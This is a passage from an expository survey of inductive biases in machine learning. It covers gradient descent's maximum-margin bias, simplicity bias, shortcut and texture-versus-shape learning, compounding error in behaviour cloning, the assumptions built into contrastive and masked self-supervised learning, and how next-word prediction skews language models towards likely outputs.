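w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 for every training example. The boundary that ŵ defines has the *maximum margin*, meaning that it lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

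This happens because each example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score y(w·x). An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one of equal norm with a score of 20. As the weights grow, their direction comes to depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary.

Convergence is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance from the final direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The loss falls like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues use this slow convergence to explain why a model can go on improving long after it classifies every training example correctly. But a model can generalise well before it gets close to the final direction. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) bounds the error on new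 inputs after T steps on m examples by roughly 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m), if a margin of γ separates the classes in the whole distribution.

In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to *homogeneous* deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. *Position* (2026) reports that they also saw margins grow during training on MNIST and CIFAR. But the theorem covers only plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues stress that other optimisers have other biases. Changing one weight at a time leads to a different kind of maximum margin. Adam, some version of which is usually used to train language models, also changes the result. Two training methods that use different optimisers can therefore have different biases even if the training signal is the same.

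### How simplicity bias offsets the number of complex functions

Large networks can fit almost any labelling of their training data, yet the functions they learn usually generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied why in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a larger version of the three-feature problem. Seven yes/no features give 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible rules. They trained fully connected networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64.

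They measured simplicity with *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. They wrote each rule as a string of 128 outputs and measured how much a standard compression scheme could shorten it.

To vary the bias, they used networks with the tanh activation function and changed the width of the distribution from which the random starting weights were drawn. (An *activation function* is the simple curve that a network applies to the output of each unit.) A wider distribution weakens these networks' preference for simple functions. On simple targets, networks with weights drawn from a narrow distribution made far fewer errors than those with weights drawn from a wide one. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ rules that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

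The difference arises because complex rules far outnumber simple ones. The number of rules with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. In the strongly biased networks, the probability that random weights produce a particular rule falls roughly as 2^−K, which cancels this growth, so simple and complex rules turn up about equally often. If the probability fell only slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), rules of a given complexity would be about 1,000 times likelier as a group than rules 100 bits simpler. Even the networks with the widest starting weights gave the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was too little to offset the greater number of complex rules.

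Mingard and colleagues also tried restricting the learners to functions at or below a set complexity. A limit below the target's complexity usually made it impossible to fit the training data, and a limit equal to it gave the lowest error. As they raised the limit further, the random learner got steadily worse, but the strongly biased network hardly changed. Its bias towards simple functions was strong enough to make the restriction nearly unnecessary.

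Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions using only the training data and each function's probability under random weights, ignoring the optimiser. The prediction captured the main trends, which counts against the alternative explanation that wider starting weights do harm by making a network harder to train. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider starting weights again led to more complex functions and more errors, with complexity measured by an estimate of how densely decision boundaries lie around the data. They couldn't repeat the full calculation on these datasets, so the evidence for images is by analogy.

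### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks with random weights. They computed each network's output over a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting picture in three ways: the average frequency of the waves needed to reproduce it, the average order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and its Lempel-Ziv compressibility. The three measures agreed closely.

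Networks with the common ReLU activation (which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise) almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised it. Network width made no difference. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, also produced fairly simple sequences of tokens, and changing its activation function affected their complexity much as it did in the small networks.

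The preference persists through training. In one task, networks had to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by M, and say whether the remainder was at most M/2. The task was run with three values of M. The smaller M is, the more often the answer flips as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data perfectly for all three values but generalised only for the largest. Some networks with other activation functions generalised for all three, once the experimenters had tuned how strongly those networks favoured complexity.

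If activation functions control the preference, one can search for better ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to adjust the activation function for each dataset, while an inner loop repeatedly trained a fresh network with it. They measured complexity by *total variation*, which is how much the output goes up and down along a straight line between two training inputs.

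In image classification, learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU, and some were almost identical to a widely used smooth variant of it. When networks were instead trained on the same images to output the digit's value as a number, a regression task, learned activations were clearly better and the networks computed more complex functions. On 16 real-world tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. Across 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single shared learned activation averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

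Learned activations are tuned on the dataset, while ReLU is not. This tuning alone can't explain the gains on other tasks, because the image classifiers got the same tuning and gained almost nothing. The networks were small and fully connected, so it is unclear how much would carry over to current architectures. Complexity doesn't fully explain accuracy, since on one set of photographs of house numbers, networks with different activations had equally complex functions but different accuracies.

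### Wilson's case for soft biases

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reported that the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data, and concluded that Occam's razor, in its usual form, does not apply to neural networks. Wilson thinks such results are surprising only if one measures complexity by counting parameters. He attributes them to a very flexible hypothesis space combined with a soft preference for simple solutions. A polynomial penalised like those of Goldblum and colleagues also behaves this way. Even at degree 150, it fits a sensible curve to structured data and can still fit pure noise exactly.

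He backs this with a bound that is decades old. Give every hypothesis h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples. The size of the hypothesis space doesn't appear, only the weight of the hypothesis the learner ended up with. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has a true error at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. At 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ the gap could be 26 points. If shorter descriptions get more weight, any network that fits the data and compresses well must generalise to new data from the same source. One such calculation guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

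Wilson goes further and calls restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. In one of his examples, a network with a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well on molecules as one with the symmetry built in. Where the data were only roughly symmetric, the soft version did much better.

The bound guarantees that a compressible network generalises, but not that training will find one. Wilson argues that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, so almost any search will find them. He cites experiments in which "guess and check", drawing random weights until some fit the data, generalised competitively with gradient descent. *Neural Redshift* reports that guess and check works with ordinary networks, but not with an architecture built to have no preference among frequencies, so the result depends on the architecture as well as on how well the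 weights fit.

Researchers still disagree about how much the optimiser adds. Soudry and colleagues call its biases crucial. Mingard and colleagues, whose own results depend little on the optimiser, think that much of the progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from these biases. Wilson claims only that they aren't necessary for respectable generalisation. Still, Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent has an advantage over typical networks that fit the same data, and it is large enough that an explanation of generalisation should include it.

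Wilson also argues that larger networks have a stronger preference for simplicity, since they compress better than smaller ones after training. *Neural Redshift* found no effect of width in random networks. The two findings are compatible if the stronger preference arises during training, but the optimiser would then play a larger role than Wilson allows. He considers it an open question why larger models compress better.

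Even a soft preference can hurt generalisation, as the usual preference for simplicity does on the tabular and arithmetic tasks of Teney and colleagues. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a problem has resisted engineers for decades, a simple solution that seems to work probably relies on an accidental cue in the training data, and that learners should avoid it.

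## What supervised learning assumes

A network's architecture and optimiser bias it whatever the training signal. Supervised learning adds further assumptions, and most of them appear in the formula that the learner minimises. Given n training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it looks for the hypothesis h in its hypothesis space with the smallest

empirical risk = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here ℓ is the loss function. The procedure is called *empirical risk minimisation* because it minimises this average in place of the true *risk*, the expected loss on the inputs the learner will receive in use.

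The label set determines which distinctions a learner has to make. ImageNet has separate classes for tabby cats and Siamese cats. If it had a single "cat" class instead, a learner could ignore the difference without increasing its training loss.

The loss determines how much each error counts. Suppose a scan has a 20% chance of showing pneumonia. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the better answer is "healthy", with an expected loss of 0.2 against 0.8 for "pneumonia". If the loss for a missed case rises to 10 and the loss for a false alarm stays at 1, "healthy" has an expected loss of 2, and "pneumonia" becomes the better answer on the same data. The loss can also affect how much a network learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages networks to stop learning once they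 find a simple predictor.

Averaging over the examples assumes that future cases will come from the same source in the same proportions. A rule that fails on a group making up 1% of the training data loses only one percentage point of accuracy on that data, but it loses fifty if the group makes up half of the cases the rule is used on.

Finally, the formula treats every label as correct. Random mistakes do limited harm. If labellers get 10% of yes/no labels wrong regardless of the input, the right label is still the most common one for every kind of input, and enough data will recover it. More data doesn't correct systematic mistakes, such as the prejudices in a bank's past loan decisions. In a similar case that Geirhos and colleagues describe, Amazon's hiring tool came to favour men. Removing the applicants' names didn't help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such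 as the name of a women's college.

### The same pictures with different labels

Four pictures show a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The colour feature is +3 for red and −3 for blue, and the shape feature is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Colour gets the larger numbers because it is the more conspicuous feature here. A linear model outputs w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape, and gradient descent starts from zero weights. The label is either the colour (red = 1, blue = −1) or the shape (circle = 1, square = −1).

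| Training pictures | Label | Learned weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for a red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Colour | (1/3, 0) | 1, meaning "red" |
| All four | Shape | (0, 1) | −1, meaning "square" |
| Red circle and blue square | Shape | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.8, closest to "circle" |

The first two rows use the same pictures, learner and loss, but the learner learns to ignore shape in one case and colour in the other. In the third row, the training set contains only the red circle and the blue square, whose labels are 1 and −1 whether the person labelling them was going by colour or by shape. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution, which relies mostly on colour because colour is encoded with larger numbers, so it classifies the red square as a circle.

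### Shortcut learning

The third row is a small example of *shortcut learning*, in which a learner uses a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the one its designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the location rule, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects around.

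A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its architecture makes it hard to use location. So although the preference for simple functions is one reason a learner takes shortcuts, which shortcut it takes depends on its other biases and the data.

The same thing happens with real data. Networks may rely on grass to recognise cows, as the snowmobile classifier could rely on snow. One classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions.

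An ordinary test set can't reveal a shortcut, because it comes from the same source as the training data and the shortcut works there too. For the same reason, more data from that source won't remove the shortcut.

### Texture against shape

The best-known experiment on shortcuts tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape, as people do. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) chose 160 pictures of objects from 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, that four standard networks all classified correctly. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin.

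People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of the 16 categories. The networks classified the same images. The *shape bias* is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To find out whether the architecture was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The labels stayed the same, but texture no longer predicted them. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to rely on shape when the training data require it. Shape is much less necessary on ordinary ImageNet, where a network that could see only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of pictures,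 compared with 10.0% of repainted ones.

Later work has cast doubt on the word "texture". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the conflict images had texture all over the background, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. Without texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they destroyed local shape by cutting the pictures into small squares and shuffling them, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

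The shape-bias score also leaves out how often a model is right. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. On their own images, which show shape and texture separately and more recognisably, ResNet-50 had almost no preference, with a texture score of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the original images. The 2018 experiment still shows that networks can learn different rules from the same labels when the pictures change, but it is weaker evidence that convolutional networks naturally prefer texture.

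### How newer models do on the test

Newer models choose shape much more often. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik et al., 2024) tested models that answer questions about images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein et al., 2026) compared several very large models, including Imagen, an image generator that can also classify images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat et al., 2025) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that were blurred, faint and nearly colourless at first and gradually became clearer, as a growing child's vision does.

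| Viewer | Shape bias | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Wolff and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Vision-language models answering questions | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, trained on images with captions | 60% | Wolff and colleagues |
| The same model, test images blurred | 96% | Wolff and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 87% | Wolff and colleagues |
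| Imagen | 99% | Wolff and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, childlike training | 90–94% | Lu and colleagues |

The large models in the table date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores don't establish how the leading models of 2026 would do.

A high score also doesn't prove that a model recognises shapes well. Blurring the test images raised OpenCLIP's score to the human level without retraining. Wolff and colleagues think Imagen's score has a similar cause, because Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing texture from the background of the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

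Lu and colleagues also tested whether models could find an abstract shape hidden in the layout of a scene. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures found 14% of the shapes, although such networks score high on the conflict images. GPT-4o found 15%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21% and the network with childlike training 36%.

Changing the training target can also affect which features a model relies on. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to ordinary supervised training on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, made models rely more on shape and less on texture.

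### Imitation as supervised learning

A learner can also acquire behaviour from labelled examples. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, the inputs are situations a demonstrator faced and the labels are the actions the demonstrator took. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is a form of behaviour cloning.

When the labels are a demonstrator's actions, assuming that they are correct means assuming that the demonstrator chose well. A learner that perfectly copies a driver who brakes too late will also brake too late. The loss also matters. If half of the demonstrators steer left around a tree and half steer right, a learner that outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error will average the two and drive into the tree.

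The assumption that test cases come from the same source as the training data is harder to satisfy when a robot learns from demonstrations than in classification, because a robot's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, change the situation it faces next. A mistake may lead to a situation that the demonstrator never met, where the robot has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

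Suppose a learner makes a mistake in 1% of the situations its demonstrator met. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, it makes one mistake in 100 steps on average. Now suppose instead that its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar territory, where every later action is wrong too. It is then wrong at step t unless it has made no mistake so far, so

expected mistakes in T steps = Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ), summed over t = 1 to T.

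This comes to about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 37 in 100. For small error rates and short tasks, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Real tasks usually fall between the two cases, because some mistakes are easy to recover from.

*DAgger* (short for "data aggregation") is a standard remedy, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how it works:

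1. The learner acts according to its current policy.
2. An expert supplies the correct action for each situation the learner reached.
3. The learner adds these examples to its training set and trains again.

An expert still provides the labels, but the situations now come from the learner's own behaviour, so the training data more closely match what the learner will encounter. The expert must be available throughout training and know what to do in situations that a competent person would have avoided.

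*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as milder when situations and actions are discrete, and cites work in which changing the loss alone may stop performance from getting worse as tasks get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that experiments showing an advantage for DAgger typically didn't isolate the effect of the loss, so some of that advantage may not come from DAgger itself.

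The problem is worse with continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that is stable by itself. Feedback between the system and a slightly wrong policy is enough to cause this. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, one millimetre becomes about 14 metres after 100 steps. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, and preliminary evidence suggests that more complex policies may avoid it too.

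### Do the alternatives do without supervision?

Problems like these led many researchers to look for methods that need fewer labels or none. Hernandez-Garcia (2020) argues in *Rethinking supervised learning* that the supposed alternatives, "unsupervised", "semi-supervised" and "self-supervised" learning, are all forms of supervised learning. In a typical self-supervised task, a program rotates a picture and the network must predict the rotation. The task still has inputs, correct outputs and a loss, and a person chose it because it seemed likely to teach the network something useful. Other methods train a network to give the same output for a picture and an altered copy, which builds in human knowledge about which alterations leave an object the same.

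Older methods that use no labels also make assumptions. Independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals, assumes that the sources are independent. Hernandez-Garcia concludes from such cases and from the no-free-lunch theorem that "purely unsupervised learning is an illusion".

The paper also disputes that people learn without supervision. Parents point at things and name them, and evolution has already shaped the brain, much as pretraining shapes a network. People also don't generalise equally well to everything. They are much worse at recognising upside-down faces, probably because they rarely see them. Hernandez-Garcia therefore recommends more and richer supervision, partly to remedy shortcuts, which the paper attributes to training very flexible models on tasks that constrain them too little.

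The argument that learning needs assumptions is convincing, but its definition of "supervision" is too broad because it covers any prior knowledge. By that definition, the childlike training of Lu and colleagues would count as extra supervision, although it changes only the pictures and adds no labels. Separating labels from inductive bias is more useful, because methods that all need a bias can still need different ones. In the rotation task, a program computes the labels, so nobody has to trust a human labeller. The designer instead assumes that photographs have a right way up and that a network must learn something about objects to find it. These assumptions are reasonable for pictures of cows but not for microscope images of cells, which have no right way up.

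## What self-supervised learning assumes

Self-supervised learning does not use human labels, but the designer still has to choose what the network will predict, so the assumptions come from that choice rather than from the labels.

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, give the general assumption as "P(X) is informative about P(Y|X)". This means a learner can infer something about which outputs go with which inputs from how the inputs are distributed. Pictures of cows look more like each other than like pictures of buses, so a learner that groups pictures by resemblance can partly separate cows from buses before it has seen any labels. The assumption fails in the three-feature problem if the inputs are drawn uniformly from all eight possibilities, because a learner could study a million unlabelled inputs without ruling out any of the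 256 rules.

### Image alterations as stated invariances

In *contrastive learning*, a program makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it, blurring it or shifting its colours. A network turns each copy into a vector, called its *representation*. Training pulls the representations of copies of the same picture together and pushes those of different pictures apart. For a copy with representation q, a partner k⁺ from the same picture and representations k⁻ from other pictures, a common form of the loss is

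loss = −ln [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ)) ].

The vectors have length 1, so q·k is largest when q and k point the same way. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in q·k. The expression is the usual classification loss for picking out the partner from the other pictures.

In the example of red and blue circles and squares, suppose the program recolours every copy at random. One copy of a circle comes out red and the other blue, and the only other picture is a red square. Let τ = 1. A network that encodes shape might give circles the vector (1, 0) and squares (0, 1). Then q·k⁺ = 1 and q·k⁻ = 0, and the loss is 0.31. A network that encodes colour instead, with red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), has q·k⁺ = 0 and q·k⁻ = 1, and its loss is 1.31. Training therefore favours shape, even without shape labels, because the designer treated colour as irrelevant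 by choosing to recolour the copies.

*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) describes contrastive learning as assuming a way to sample pairs that should have similar representations. Which pairs should be similar depends on the *downstream task*, the task the network is later used for. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020), Xiao, Wang and colleagues found that ignoring colour generally seemed to help with classifying animals into broad categories, but it hurt with telling apart many kinds of flowers and birds, where colour may be what distinguishes two species.

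To separate these effects, they trained a network with several output branches. One branch ignored colour, rotation and texture alike, and each of the others kept information about one of the three. A simple classifier using only the first branch recognised 38.5% of pictures from a set of 1,010 species. Adding the colour-sensitive branch raised this to 42.9%. On 100 ImageNet categories, the same addition raised accuracy only from 78.5% to 79.7%. (Part of both gains may come from simply giving the classifier more features.)

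Rotation gives a more direct test. Xiao and colleagues trained a network with MoCo, a standard contrastive method. They then trained a classifier on its representations to identify which of four orientations an image was in, and it was right 61.1% of the time. When they added rotation to the alterations used in MoCo's training, this fell to 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the 100 object categories also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

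The choice of alterations also affects how well a network handles unusual pictures. A version of the branched network that used rotation did better than MoCo on photographs of objects in unusual positions (34.2% against 29.2%) but worse on pictures with added noise, blur or bad weather (42.7% against 48.2%). A version that used random textures instead scored 30.1% on the first test and 51.3% on the second. No set of alterations was best for everything, and a designer who doesn't know the downstream task can't tell which properties to keep.

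### The same loss with different architectures

The loss and the alterations don't fully determine what the network learns. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to earlier theories that predicted downstream accuracy from these two alone. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and its label depends only on the first few entries. The alteration keeps those entries and multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so every altered copy can still be matched to its exact input, even though the alteration seems a sensible way to mark the other entries as irrelevant.

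This loophole allows useless representations. Suppose four inputs labelled A, A, B and B have representations at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. A single cut-off between 2 and 3 separates the classes. If the second and third inputs swap positions, the order becomes A, B, A, B, and no single cut-off works. The loss stays the same, because the copies of each input are still together and the same four positions are still in use. Saunshi and colleagues prove a similar result for cases where copies of different inputs never coincide and the representation has few dimensions compared with the number of inputs. For any such representation, another has an equal or lower loss but is almost useless downstream.

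They also trained several models on the lists:

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Lowest possible loss, useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of the three trained models, the linear model has the worst contrastive loss but the best downstream performance. The more flexible networks can partly scramble the inputs, but the linear model's restriction bias prevents it from doing so.

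Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern with CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared a convolutional network, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, an architecture with neither convolution nor attention. The three behaved similarly with the full set of standard alterations, but differed more without cropping and flipping. The researchers then added a few pseudorandom pixels to each picture that identified the picture without visibly changing it. The transformer and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the convolutional network, but classifiers using their representations did little better than guessing. The extra pixels didn't affect the convolutional network, which remained accurate. These results come from pictures that the networks hadn't seen in training, so overfitting doesn't explain them.

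Ordinary alterations leave enough detail to identify the original picture almost every time. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to tell which of 5,000 pictures of one class an altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies. A network could therefore match altered copies almost perfectly without learning features useful for other tasks, so contrastive learning must owe part of its success to the architecture and the training procedure. The problem also appeared with text. On news articles, a model that ignores word order reached about 90% downstream accuracy with every alteration they tried, while a transformer could reach a low contrastive loss and still do badly downstream.

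*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) explains how an architecture can help. Data usually contain many possible groupings, and a model with limited capacity recovers those that suit its architecture and ignores many of the others. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), the contrastive loss fails to recover the structure behind data that violate a certain diversity condition, however many examples there are, unless the designer constrains the model.

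### A hidden assumption of equal-sized groups

Training a network to give two copies of a picture the same representation has a trivial solution, which is to give every picture the same representation. Designers usually prevent this with a term in the loss that spreads the representations out. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that this remedy adds an assumption of its own. They proved that several popular methods are variants of k-means, an old algorithm for sorting data into groups, and share its preference for groups of roughly equal size. (For SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, the proof needs some extra conditions.)

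The preference for groups of equal size is easiest to see in a method called MSN, which gives each picture a probability of belonging to each group. MSN averages these probabilities over a *batch*, the set of pictures used in one training step, and rewards a high entropy of the average. With two groups, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits. If a batch contains 90 dogs and 10 cats, and half of the 100 pictures were taken in bright light, sorting by brightness earns more of this reward than sorting by species.

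Assran and colleagues tested this by changing only how they put the batches together. In one condition, each batch contained pictures from 960 ImageNet classes. In the other, each batch contained pictures from only 8 classes for SimCLR, and 2 for MSN and a third method, VICReg. Every picture was equally likely to appear in either condition. Grouping a two-class batch by class gives two large groups, so a network biased towards many equal groups must use other differences between the pictures. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the batches had few classes.

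| Method | ImageNet objects | Plant and animal species | Distance to an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The first three methods, which use the spreading term, became much worse at recognising objects and species but not at judging distance. Pictures generated from the groups that MSN had learned suggest a reason, because the groups tended to match kinds of objects when each batch had many classes, but shapes, poses or textures when it had two.

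Researchers pasted handwritten digits into the corners of photographs, with some digits much more common than others. A network trained to sort the images into groups of equal size discarded the information about which digit appeared. When the researchers changed the loss to favour groups whose sizes matched the digits' actual frequencies, the network kept that information.

Replacing the equal-size preference with the true class sizes also helped on a collection of plant and animal photographs in which some species are much more common than others, raising species classification accuracy from 29.1% to 32.1%. A generic preference for a few large groups and many small ones, which needs no knowledge of the true sizes, gave 30.1%. But neither assumption about group sizes is better in general. After pretraining on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size, the generic preference lowered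 accuracy on the same species from 41.9% to 22.0%.

### Predicting hidden parts of a picture

In the batch experiment, the two methods without the spreading term, MAE and data2vec, hardly changed. Both train a network on pictures with parts hidden. MAE, short for masked autoencoder, predicts the hidden pixels, while data2vec predicts the representation that a network computes from the full picture.

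Predicting pixels assumes that whatever changes the pixels a lot is worth representing. Suppose a hidden patch has a brightness of +3 or −3 and a detail of +1 or −1, each equally likely, and the network can represent only one of the two. If it represents the brightness and predicts 0 for the detail, its squared error is 1. If it represents the detail and predicts 0 for the brightness, the error is 9. The loss therefore favours brightness, even if a later classifier needs only the detail. An advantage of pixel targets is that they have no trivial solution, because the pixels are fixed in advance and a constant prediction will be wrong for most of them.

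When the target is a representation, the network can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. But training also shapes the target, so the network could again predict perfectly by making the representation constant. Assran and colleagues note that data2vec avoids this through its architecture and carefully chosen settings, without an explicit term that compares the images in a batch. The designer therefore has to rely on those choices to control which details the representation keeps.

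The experiment is evidence that neither method depends much on equal-sized groups. It doesn't show which method learns more useful representations, since it compares each one only with itself on different batches.

### What next-word prediction favours

Pretraining adjusts a language model to minimise the average of −ln P(next token | earlier text), where a *token* is a word or piece of a word. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training distribution. If one word follows a passage 70% of the time, the best prediction gives it a probability of 0.7, whether or not the resulting statement is true. The designer assumes that what people often write is a good guide to what the model should write.

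McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that this would affect even tasks in which probability is irrelevant, such as decoding a message in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given the input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

For a cipher, only one output fits the input, so a perfect decoder gives every other output a first factor of zero and the second factor makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly leaves several candidates open. Say the first factor is 0.9 for the correct message and 0.1 for a wrong one, but the wrong one is 20 times as common in ordinary text. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong message gets a probability of 69%. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model computes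 the two factors separately, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.)

"Embers of Autoregression" tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a simple cipher. The likely outputs for the cipher were 100 sentences from a news site. The very unlikely outputs were made from the same sentences by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length and then shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the very unlikely ones. When asked to put a reversed list of words back in order, it was right 97% of the time for likely sentences and 53% for unlikely ones.

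The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. Task frequency also had an effect. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare form of similar difficulty. On a cipher with a rare shift, it turned a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning into fluent English that had almost nothing to do with the message: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

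These experiments used plain prompts, and McCoy and colleagues say that better prompting can raise accuracy substantially. They claim that unlikely text is harder for such models, not that it is impossible.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. It did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. On most tasks, it did about equally well on common and rare versions until the experimenters made the tasks harder. For instance, when they used lists in which every word began with the letter i, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with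 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

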